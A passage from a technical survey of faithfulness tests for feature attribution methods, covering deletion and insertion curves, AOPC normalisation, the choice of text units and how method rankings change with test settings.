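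| Map F | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.205 | 0.344 |

Without the division, method E is slightly better because the picture on which the model was confident dominates the average. Dividing makes both pictures count equally, and method F is then better. However, dividing also makes the result unstable when the starting score is very low. If the model starts at 0.02 and rises to 0.04 by chance, the divided score is 2.

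Schinagl and colleagues' results show how much the starting scores can affect unadjusted areas. They tested each method once for the class the model predicted and once for the correct class, which differ when the model is wrong. For ViT-B/16, all ten entries in their comparison had a lower deletion area for the correct class (0.132 instead of 0.142 for TIS, for example), which would normally suggest better maps. But all ten also had a lower insertion area (0.597 instead of 0.638 for TIS), which would suggest worse ones. This is probably because the model gives the correct class a low score on pictures it gets wrong, which lowers every curve.

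Some testers also correct for the score of the empty picture by replacing each score fₖ with (fₖ − f_end)/(f₀ − f_end), so that every curve runs from 1 to 0. Schulz and colleagues did this with averages over the whole dataset. For single inputs, the correction fails when the first and last scores are nearly equal, because the denominator is close to zero. This is common in regression. A model may predict almost the same price for a house and for the reference house that supplies the replacement values, even though they differ in many features.

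Hama and colleagues therefore subtract instead of dividing. They draw a straight line from the first score to the last and measure the area between this line and the curve. If the model simply adds up its features' contributions, a random order gives an area of zero on average, so the line works as a random baseline.

If features interact, the straight line can be misleading. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 when both the head and the flank of a cow are visible, and 0 otherwise. Whichever part is removed first, the scores are 1, 0, 0, while the straight line gives 1, 0.5, 0. Every order, even a random one, therefore beats the line. The area between the LeRF and MoRF curves doesn't have this problem. Hama and colleagues prove that it's zero on average for random orders, however the features interact.

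### Probabilities, logits and accuracy

Logits are the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the first class's logit minus the second's. When this probability is near 0 or 1, it changes little as z changes. A fall in z from 6 to 5 lowers it only from 0.998 to 0.993, while a fall from 1 to 0 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.50.

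Suppose a picture of a cow is divided into three strips. The head adds 6 to the logit for "cow", the flank adds 4 and the grass adds 1. The logit is −5 for the empty picture and 6 for the intact one. The areas below use the trapezoid rule, and a lower area is better.

| Order of removal | Logits | Probabilities | Area, logits | Area, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, flank, grass | 6, 0, −4, −5 | 0.998, 0.500, 0.018, 0.007 | −1.17 | 0.34 |
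| Flank, grass, head | 6, 2, 1, −5 | 0.998, 0.881, 0.731, 0.007 | 1.17 | 0.70 |
| Grass, head, flank | 6, 5, −1, −5 | 0.998, 0.993, 0.269, 0.007 | 1.50 | 0.59 |

Removing the strips in order of their true contributions gives the best result on both scales. Hama and colleagues prove that this always holds when the probability is an increasing function of a sum of contributions, as it is in logistic regression. The ranking of the two imperfect orders depends on the scale. Removing the flank first is better with logits because it immediately lowers the score by 4, but removing the grass and then the head is better with probabilities because it takes the model past the point where it stops recognizing a cow.

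Hama and colleagues say probabilities are perhaps easier to interpret, while Gevaert and colleagues use logits. With more than two classes, the probability for "cow" can also fall because the logit for another class rises, even if the logit for "cow" stays the same. Logits can be negative, as in the table, so dividing by the starting score doesn't always make sense.

To take the other classes into account, Gevaert and colleagues also count how many of the top-ranked pixels they must remove before the model predicts a different class. This measure needs no area, but the step size still limits its precision. With steps of 10%, the tester would know only that the change required removing somewhere between, say, 10% and 20% of the pixels.

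A related option is to record accuracy, as Nielsen and colleagues do. Accuracy is the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly, so for a single picture it can only be 0 or 1. A fall in the probability of "cow" from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't change it if "cow" remains the top class.

Schinagl and colleagues report both probability and accuracy for two vision transformers, for both the predicted and the correct class. When they removed the most relevant parts first, all ten entries ranked in the same order on both measures in all four cases. When they tested the opposite end of the relevance ranking, using insertion for probability and least-relevant-first removal for accuracy, two pairs of entries swapped places between the measures. One swap was for first place. For the predicted class on ViT-B/32, TIS was ahead of the refined version of their own method by 0.001 on probability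 and behind it by 0.004 on accuracy.

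## Removing tokens, words or sentences from text

The removal test works the same way for text as for images, but a text has far fewer units to remove. A sentence may have only 12 words, so running the model after every removal takes little computation. But with so few words, removing one more or one fewer can change the result. What counts as a unit is also less obvious, because language models split some words into pieces.

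### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard measures for text come from a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the words that support each answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define them as follows. Let x be the text, r its top-scored words, and f the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r),

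sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "The film starts slowly but the last half hour is absolutely wonderful" a probability of 0.90 for "positive", and an attribution method ranks "wonderful" first. If removing that word lowers the probability to 0.10, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. If "wonderful" alone gets a probability of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. In the terms used for images, comprehensiveness comes from MoRF deletion, and sufficiency comes from inserting the most relevant words into an empty text.

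Both measures depend on how many words count as top-scored. DeYoung and colleagues choose this number in two ways. The first is to fix it for each dataset at the average number of words that people marked. The second is to remove (or keep) the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and average the results. They call this average the AOPC. Like the version for images, it includes a zero term for the intact text, so the sum of the five drops is divided by six.

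On film reviews, they found these averages:

| Scores from | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random numbers | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME scored best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Gradients scored better than attention weights on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims, sufficiency barely distinguished some methods from chance. Attention weights and random scores both got 0.122, and gradients did worse with 0.136.

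The five percentages are unevenly spaced but weighted equally, and three of them are 10% or less. The average therefore favours methods that rank a few decisive words at the very top over methods that rank the whole text well.

### Rounding in short texts

In the 12-word sentence above, the five percentages come to 0.12, 0.6, 1.2, 2.4 and 6 words. The tester has to round these numbers, but the formula doesn't specify how. Suppose "wonderful" is ranked first and removing it causes the whole drop of 0.80, so removing more words changes nothing.

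| | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words removed, rounded down | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.48 |
| Words removed, rounded to nearest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.64 |
| Words removed, rounded up | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.80 |

The same explanation of the same prediction scores 0.48 or 0.80. Including the zero term from DeYoung and colleagues' formula changes these scores to 0.40 and 0.67.

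Rounding can also change which of two methods does better. Suppose removing the first word chosen by method G causes a drop of 0.60 and removing more words adds nothing to it, while the drop for method H is 0.25 after one word and 0.80 after two or more. Rounding down gives G an average drop of 0.36 and H 0.37. Rounding up gives G 0.60 and H 0.58, because the result after one word now counts twice.

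Rounding percentages to whole tokens is not a problem in long documents. Texts in ERASER's Evidence Inference dataset average 4,761 tokens, so 1% is about 48 tokens. But texts in its e-SNLI dataset average 16 tokens, so even 5% is less than one token. For short texts, removing one word at a time avoids rounding and takes only a dozen or so model runs.

### Tokens, words, phrases and sentences

Language models read text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Many attribution methods score each token, so tokens are the easiest unit to remove. But removing one piece of a word can leave a different word behind. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attribution, gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Removing "sp" leaves a real word with an unrelated meaning. DistilBERT, a small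 language model, splits "unloading" into "un" and "loading", so removing "un" reverses the meaning. The model's output may then change because of the new word rather than the missing evidence.

Even a whole word can be too small a unit to remove. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) gives the example of a negative film review that contains the phrase "very little positive". Removing "very little" leaves "positive", which points to the opposite class. Removing the whole phrase tests its contribution without adding praise to the review.

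MExGen, the framework in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024), scores sentences first and then splits some of them into phrases or words. It finds phrases, up to a maximum length, by analysing the sentence's grammar. Splitting only some sentences saves model runs on long documents, but the final ranking mixes sentences with much smaller units. The paper therefore plots the change in output against the share of tokens removed, so that removing a 30-word sentence doesn't count the same as removing one word.

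Larger units can also hide differences between methods. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, compared six methods on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In one example about shipyard workers, no two methods chose the same top four tokens, yet most chose at least one token from each of the phrases "are standing" and "are unloading". Across the dataset, the methods differed less when compared by phrase than by token. This suggests that a faithfulness test that removes phrases would often remove the same text for several methods, making them harder to distinguish. The study measured agreement between methods, so it doesn't show that phrases give a better faithfulness test.

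### Pooling token scores into larger units

If a method scores tokens and the test removes words, the tester has to combine the scores of each word's pieces. Suppose "un" and "loading" each score 0.3 and "ships", a single token, scores 0.4. Adding the scores gives "unloading" 0.6 and ranks it first. Averaging them or taking the highest gives it 0.3 and ranks "ships" first. If the scores are contributions that add up, the sum is correct, because removing the word removes both pieces. But if the scores are noisy or only show sensitivity, the sum favours rare words simply because the tokenizer splits them into more pieces. Positive and negative scores can also cancel, as they can inside an image patch.

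The same choice arises for sentences, and it matters more there because sentences vary more in length. Image segments of unequal size raise the same issue. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to get sentence scores. A long sentence with one decisive word then gets a low score, even though removing the sentence also removes that word.

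Methods that work by removing text can avoid pooling word scores by removing whole sentences, but they then score the same units that the test removes, as the Shapley values for superpixels did. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) reports a sentence-deletion test on 142 film-review texts with two parts joined by "but". Methods that could score only words did poorly when the researchers added up their word scores, which the paper attributes to errors accumulating in the sum. However, the paper's own method scored the larger units directly, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the method from the effect of pooling.

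Research on speech provides similar evidence. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) scored spoken words in two ways, by altering whole words and by pooling fine-grained scores within each word. Altering whole words gave much more consistent scores across different representations of the audio. Consistency doesn't guarantee that the scores are correct, but scores that change with the representation are a poor basis for choosing which word to remove.

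### Deleting or masking

A tester can delete a word, which shortens the text, or replace it with a mask token, a placeholder that some models are trained to process. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves fluent text with the opposite meaning. Masking keeps every other word in its place, but the model can still detect that a word is missing and may infer it from the context.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) used mask tokens for BERT and similar models. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they replaced its words with the token that marks the end of a text. For GPT-2, removing the highest-scored words first then had about the same effect as removing the lowest-scored words first. Edin and colleagues suspect that end markers in the middle of a sentence quickly disrupt the model, even when the words they replace are unimportant. In that case, the test can't distinguish good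 attributions from bad ones.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts a removal test as valid only if the model's training included the kind of altered input that the test uses. Deleting single tokens would often fail this condition for a classifier trained on complete sentences. Deleting whole sentences probably comes closer to meeting it, since the remaining sentences are intact.

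### Why scores from different models are hard to compare

Even a perfect attribution gets different scores on different models. Edin and colleagues show this with four small models that take four features as input, each present (1) or absent (0). All four models output 1 when every feature is present. The AOPC here is the average drop in output after removing one, two, three and four features, leaving out the term for removing none. The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC across all removal orders.

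| Model | Output | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| f₂ | 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| f₃ | 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| f₄ | 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

For f₁, the best order removes the contributions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The cumulative drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, with an average of 0.75. For f₂, the best order gives cumulative drops of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with an average of 0.90. Both orders are perfect, but f₂ relies mostly on one feature, so its output falls sooner.

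In f₃, x₁ and x₂ can replace each other, like two words of praise when one is enough, so removing either one changes nothing until the other is gone too. In f₄, both members of a pair are necessary, so removing one loses the contribution of both. As a result, the worst possible order for f₄ scores 0.65, higher than the best possible order for f₃. Comparing the raw scores would therefore suggest that the worst explanation of f₄ is more faithful than the best explanation of f₃.

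The limits also vary between real models. On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found an upper limit of around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the first model and poor for the second. The limits also vary between inputs, because a model may rely on one word in one review and several in another.

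### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues correct for these limits with

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC).

The limits are for the same model and input. (The paper's printed formula subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest, as this report does.) An AOPC of 0.70 becomes 0.80 for f₁ and 0.64 for f₂.

Edin and colleagues define sufficiency as the AOPC from removing the lowest-scored words first. This is the same removal order as keeping the top-scored words, but the AOPC averages over every step, including those that leave the text nearly complete, whereas DeYoung and colleagues never keep more than half the text. Under Edin and colleagues' definitions, the lowest AOPC is both the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness, so one pair of limits normalises both measures.

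Trying every removal order gives the exact limits. A text of N words has N! orders, or about 479 million for 12 words. Many orders pass through the same shortened texts, so a program that stores the model's outputs would need only 2¹² = 4,096 model runs for those 12 words. This number doubles with each additional word, which makes an exact search impractical for long texts.

For longer texts, they use beam search:

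1. Try removing each word on its own and keep the B removals with the highest total drop.
2. Extend each of these partial orders by every remaining word, and again keep the best B.
3. Continue until no words are left. The best complete order gives the estimate of the highest AOPC.
4. Repeat the search, keeping the lowest totals instead, to estimate the lowest AOPC.

The amount of computation grows with B·N². With B = 5, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on a fast graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens about ten minutes.

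A search with a small B can miss the true limits. For f₃, no single removal changes the output, so a search with B = 1 picks the first feature arbitrarily. If it picks x₃, it picks x₄ next because that gives an immediate drop of 0.3, and it ends with an AOPC of 0.40 instead of 0.60. Edin and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in models trained on AG News, a collection of news articles. These models needed B = 1,000 for stable limits, while B = 5 was enough for the other datasets. Edin and colleagues recommend doubling B until the limits stop changing.

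### Which rankings normalisation changed

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods on five datasets. They compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
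|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation often changed the order of the models a lot. For example, with the attribution method DecompX on short Yelp reviews, one model scored higher than another on comprehensiveness (0.61 against 0.51), but after exact normalisation it scored lower (0.69 against 0.84). Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compare unnormalised scores between models, including the study by Nielsen and colleagues, and say that these studies' conclusions may need to be re-evaluated.

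The order of attribution methods on the same model changed much less. As with dividing by the starting score, this order can change only when the tester averages over several texts. Normalisation can change it by giving more weight to texts with a narrow range. Correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 mean that some pairs of methods did swap places, although Edin and colleagues say that normalisation did not alter the ranking within a model. Someone choosing between two methods with close scores should therefore check whether normalisation changes their order.

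Normalisation had a larger effect on short texts. Edin and colleagues think this is because long texts contain many words the model ignores, and removing these words adds many steps without changing the average. The raw scores and their limits then move closer together.

Normalisation doesn't explain why some models still score lower. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on film reviews, but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same film reviews. The RoBERTa model may combine words in ways that attribution methods handle badly, or the upper limit may be partly artificial. The search looks for any order that makes the output fall fast, even if it merely produces confusing texts, and a faithful attribution need not match such an order.

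### Other cut-offs

Later studies often change ERASER's percentages. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) uses 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the tokens, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues compute the area up to 20%. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) keeps ERASER's percentages.

The share of tokens removed can determine which method looks better, because the methods' curves can cross. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared their method C-LIME with PartitionSHAP, which gives groups of neighbouring tokens the same score. In the cases they plotted, removing the tokens C-LIME ranked highest caused the larger change up to at least the top 10% of tokens, but the curves crossed further on. A tester who looked only at a point beyond the crossing would prefer PartitionSHAP. The two methods also divided the text differently,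 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the units. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did give another competitor, a version of LIME from the Captum library, the same units as their own methods.

Some cut-offs depend on the saliency scores. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) removes 10% to 100% of the tokens with positive scores. If one method gives positive scores to 2 of 12 words and another to 10, the final step removes 2 words for the first and 10 for the second. DFKI's catalogue lists a similar approach, which removes features until their scores add up to a set share of the total. In both cases, a method can do better on comprehensiveness by spreading its scores over more words.

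Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, let the number of top tokens vary with each text and method. A token counts as a top token if its score is above the text's average and higher than both neighbours' scores. This rule selected about 4.5 tokens per text for PartitionSHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients. With a fixed number of tokens, LIME, PartitionSHAP and plain gradients agreed best with other methods and with people, but this advantage disappeared with the dynamic number. The study measured agreement, not faithfulness. A removal test with this cut-off would remove different amounts of text for different methods.

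### Replacing the cut-off with partial removal

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, remove the cut-off. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. For soft sufficiency, they keep each number with a probability equal to the token's attribution score and set the rest to zero, so a token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of its numbers. For soft comprehensiveness, they instead set each number to zero with that probability, so the highest-scored tokens lose the most.

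Soft comprehensiveness rated a real attribution above a random one in 52.9% of comparisons, against 39.4% for the ordinary version averaged over ERASER's five percentages. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% for the soft version and 34.9% for the ordinary one. The soft versions did better, but only soft comprehensiveness exceeded the 50% that a coin flip would get without ties.

Switching to soft comprehensiveness also changed which method looked best. Real DeepLift scores beat random ones in 56.1% of comparisons with soft comprehensiveness, the highest of five methods, but in 37.2% with the ordinary version, the second lowest. Repeated words may explain the difference. In one medical abstract, DeepLift's top 20% of tokens included many repeated words, such as the drug name "aliskiren", and removing them lowered the model's output slightly less than removing a random 20%, which contained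 fewer repetitions.

Zhao and Aletras also varied the number of removed tokens and found no single best number. For short texts, removing more tokens first made it easier to tell real attributions from random ones, then harder, because a large enough random selection also contains the important words.

Soft removal has its own problem, because the amount of information it removes depends on the size of the scores as well as their ranking. If one method gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and another gives them half those scores, both rank the words identically. But soft sufficiency keeps 2.6 words' worth of information on average for the first method and 1.3 for the second. Huang and Chan measured this effect on film reviews with a Llama model. Their version randomly keeps or blanks out whole tokens rather than single numbers within them.

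| Scores from | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (their own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLift | 20 | 0.087 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Input-times-gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second, ahead of six real methods, because they kept about 80 words. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and compute the area under the resulting curve. Random scores then came last on the film reviews for both Llama and a second model, Mistral.

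The correction works less well for comprehensiveness. On SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences, random scores ranked first for one of the two models and second for the other. On average over five datasets, they beat at least two of the eight real methods on each model. Equalising the amount of text therefore removes one bias, but the corrected test still doesn't always score real attributions above random ones.

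### Large language models

When a large language model answers a question from a long document, users often want to know which passages the answer came from. Because the output is a text instead of a class, testers usually record how probable the original answer remains after they remove part of the document. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two common tests. One removes the highest-ranked passages and measures the drop in the original answer's log-probability. The other removes various combinations of passages and checks whether the passages' scores predict the changes in that log-probability. Neither test checks whether the model's new answer is correct.

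The unit removed also varies in text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which introduces the method AT2, allows the unit to be a sentence, a word or a token. *ReAGent* (2024) applies soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency to generated text, so removal happens below the token level.

In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), the attributions of different language models agreed much more when the researchers deleted sentences (median 0.451) than when they deleted single words (0.168). The paper examines whether one model's attributions predict another's, which would help with models whose internals are not public. Some deleted sentences came from the question or the instructions, which affect every model, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap. Agreement between open models was still 0.394 for sentences from the passage alone, compared with 0.165 for words. Deleting a word may have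 a small effect that depends on the details of each model, while deleting a sentence removes information that all of them need.

In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) come closest to isolating how the choice of text unit affects attribution methods. They trace a statement in a conversation back to the earlier messages it depends on. They ran three methods on about 60 statements from each of two datasets, first with sentences as the units and then with words, using the same Llama model. They scored the results against annotated chains of sources, using F1 for how well the recovered links matched the annotated ones and source recall for the share of original sources found.

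- Average attention did better with sentences, by 0.16 in F1 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other.
- AT2 also did better with sentences on the first dataset (by 0.11), but the results on the second were mixed.
- AttnTrace, which repeatedly runs the model on random parts of the text, did better with words. On the second dataset, its F1 rose by 0.07 and its source recall by 0.28.

Tang and colleagues suggest that sentences help attention-based methods because they average out high scores on punctuation and common words, while smaller units give AttnTrace finer control over what it leaves out. A gain of 0.28 could change a ranking. In the main evaluation, which used sentences and four models, average attention had a source recall of 0.869 on the second dataset, compared with 0.648 for AttnTrace. These figures come from a larger set of conversations, so they can't simply be combined with the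 gain.

### Whether text units alone can reverse a ranking

None of these studies shows that changing only the unit of removal reverses the ranking of two attribution methods in a faithfulness test on text. Tang and colleagues found that changing the unit had opposite effects on different methods, but they compared the results with annotations instead of removing text. *Surrogate Fidelity* compares models, not attribution methods.

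The reversals that do appear have other causes. Zhao and Aletras used partial instead of complete removal, Huang and Chan equalised the amount of text, and Edin and colleagues rescaled the scores, which mainly changed the order of the models.

Changing only the unit of removal could still, in principle, reverse which of two methods does better. The four-pixel example, in which pooling caused such a reversal, works just as well with four tokens that form two words. To find out how often this happens, a tester would have to score the tokens once with each of several methods, then remove tokens in one test, words in another and sentences in a third, using the same model and replacement throughout. The tests should compare results at equal shares of text removed, because the top sentence may make up 20% of a document, while the top token makes up less than 1%.

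## Reported cases in which the ranking of methods changed

The studies of text don't isolate the effect of the unit on the ranking of attribution methods, but some studies of images come closer. Several report that a different method ranked first after the researchers changed the test's settings. In most of these studies, they changed several settings at once, so the new ranking may have little to do with granularity.

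### When a reversal counts as an effect of granularity

Suppose method A beats method B when a tester replaces single pixels with grey, but B beats A when the tester replaces patches with blur. The change in unit, the change in replacement or the combination of the two could have caused the reversal. Such a reversal shows an effect of granularity only if both tests use the same model, images, removal order, replacement, stopping point, recorded output and area formula. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) similarly points out that, for insertion and deletion scores, the replacement, the masking procedure and the spacing of the measurements jointly determine which altered images the model receives.

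The saliency maps also have to stay the same. Some methods, such as RISE and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), use random samples, so computing a map twice gives slightly different scores.

Switching from removing one pixel per step to removing one 14 by 14 patch per step changes both the unit of removal and the share of the picture removed per step. To isolate the effect of the unit, a tester could remove the 196 highest-scored pixels per step in one test and one patch of 196 pixels per step in the other.

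The reversal should also be larger than chance variation. Suppose A leads B by 0.005 in one test and trails it by 0.005 in the other, both on 100 images. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across images, the average difference has a standard error of 0.01. Both leads are smaller than that, so a different set of 100 images might not show the reversal.

### Single pixels against patches

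Schulz and colleagues' comparison of two tile sizes comes close to this standard because it used the same models, methods and replacement for both. With the larger tiles, a different method ranked first on ResNet-50, but nearly all pairs of methods kept their order.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared units that differ more. They computed maps with nine attribution methods and three controls that ignore the model: random scores, an edge filter and a central blob. They used 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 much smaller ones from CIFAR-10.

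They ran two MoRF deletion tests on these maps, one removing single pixels and one removing patches. On ImageNet, the pixel test removed 224 pixels in each of 224 steps, and the patch test removed one 14 by 14 square (196 pixels) per step. Both used black filler. Because the share removed per step was almost the same, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of removing patches instead of single pixels.

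On CIFAR-10, the two tests' rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.79, so about 7 of the 66 pairs changed order, assuming 12 entries without ties. On ImageNet, Stassin and colleagues report no significant correlation between the two tests for either ResNet-50 or VGG-16. A moderate correlation among only 12 entries can fail to reach significance, especially after their correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, switching from pixels to patches appears to reorder methods much more than switching from 8 by 8 to 14 by 14 tiles.

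Patch size may explain why the two datasets gave different results. The ImageNet patches had 196 pixels, but the CIFAR-10 patches had only 4, so the patch test on CIFAR-10 was still close to a single-pixel test. However, the images and the trained networks also differed.

Stassin and colleagues then repeated the ImageNet tests on ResNet-50 with black, white and two kinds of random filler. The rankings for different fillers had correlations above 0.85 with patches, but some correlations were below 0.2 with single pixels. The choice of filler therefore mattered more with single pixels, possibly because it affects the contrast of the artificial edges around scattered pixels.

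The more stable patch test wasn't necessarily more accurate. On ResNet-50, both tests gave the random map a good rank.

### Forty settings and up to 23 rankings

Blücher and colleagues varied the settings more systematically, combining four superpixel counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) with five replacements and two versions of ResNet50 for a total of 40 settings. In each setting, they ranked five attribution methods and a random baseline on 100 ImageNet images. The attribution methods were LRP, integrated gradients, input-times-gradient, Saliency, and a version of Saliency averaged over noisy copies of the image.

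The 40 settings produced 17 different rankings in the MoRF order and 23 in the LeRF order. Blücher and colleagues warn that someone could, in principle, promote any method by picking the setting where it does best.

These counts can make the disagreement look larger than it is, because a single swap between neighbouring methods creates a new ranking. For example, three pairs of close methods that swap independently produce eight rankings. The random baseline is also one of the six entries, and it beat established methods in settings where the model recognised few of the altered images. With only 100 images, some swaps between close methods could be due to chance.

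But some of the changes affected first place. Blücher and colleagues give this example for three of the methods:

| Replacement | Removal order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content from a random training image | MoRF | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Content from a random training image | LeRF | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting | MoRF | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
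| Diffusion inpainting | LeRF | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Changing the replacement moved integrated gradients from first to last in the MoRF order and from last to first in the LeRF order. Blücher and colleagues attribute this to the replacement and the removal order, not to the number of superpixels.

Blücher and colleagues' experiment also provides the data needed to study granularity. For each of the ten combinations of a replacement and a model, they used four settings that differ only in the number of superpixels. Changing this number changes both the unit and the share removed per step, since one of 25 superpixels covers 4% of the picture and one of 5,000 covers 0.02%. But they sort the rankings by reliability score, the area under the random baseline, instead of comparing the four settings within each combination.

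They summarise the effect of each setting with a correlation, which they compute in three steps:

1. Find the most common ranking, which is the same for MoRF and LeRF.
2. Score each of the 40 rankings by its similarity to the most common one. The measure, called nDCG, penalises differences near the top more than differences near the bottom.
3. Correlate these similarity scores with the number of superpixels, the replacement, the model and the reliability score.

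| | MoRF | LeRF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of superpixels | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Replacement | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Model | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Reliability score | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Random sorting, standard deviation | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The values for the number of superpixels are more than three times the standard deviation for random sorting, so this number probably affected the rankings. Each number of superpixels appears equally often with every replacement and both models, so an uneven mix of settings can't explain the correlation.

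The correlation doesn't show how often the top method changed, because a ranking can also differ from the most common one below first place. Nor does it show which rankings are correct. The most common ranking depends on the settings the researchers chose, so a different mix of replacements might have changed it. A single correlation can also understate an effect whose direction depends on another setting. For example, smaller superpixels made the altered pictures less recognisable with grey filler but more recognisable with inpainting.

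The correlation of 0.57 for the replacement isn't directly comparable with the 0.57 for the number of superpixels. Unlike the numbers of superpixels, the five replacements have no natural order, so Blücher and colleagues tried all 120 possible orders and reported the highest correlation. That correlation would probably be positive even if the replacement had no effect. The table may therefore overstate the importance of the replacement compared with the number of superpixels.

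In the MoRF order, the reliability score predicted the rankings better than any single setting did. This suggests that the number of superpixels and the replacement affect the ranking partly in the same way, by changing how well the model recognises a damaged picture.

One comparison in their appendix uses 500 superpixels and the standard ResNet50 throughout. Integrated gradients did better than Saliency when superpixels were replaced with the mean colour, but apparently not when they were inpainted with the cv2 algorithm. Changing the replacement alone seems to have reversed the order.

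### Searching for settings that favour one method

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how far someone could steer a comparison by choosing among settings that other researchers commonly use. They compared LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP on four collections:

| Collection | Pictures | Images tested | Model | Pixels removed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
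| MNIST | handwritten digits | 1,000 | LeNet | 14, 28 or 56 |
| FashionMNIST | clothes | 1,000 | LeNet | 14, 28 or 56 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | chest X-rays | 500 | LeNet | 14, 28 or 56 |
| ImageNet | photographs | 100 | ResNet18 | 112, 224 or 448 |

They replaced every pixel in the picture, in order from highest-scored to lowest. The unit was always a single pixel, so the last column lists step sizes. They also varied the replacement (normally distributed noise, uniform noise or blur) and whether they normalised the maps' scores first. This gave 18 combinations per collection.

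The starting setting was uniform noise, no normalisation, and 28 pixels per step for the small pictures or 224 for ImageNet. For each method, they then searched for the combination of settings that most favoured it over the other two. On PneumoniaMNIST, each of the three methods came first under some combination. Lower scores are better, but only scores in the same row are comparable.

| PneumoniaMNIST setting | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
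|---|---|---|---|
| Starting setting | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
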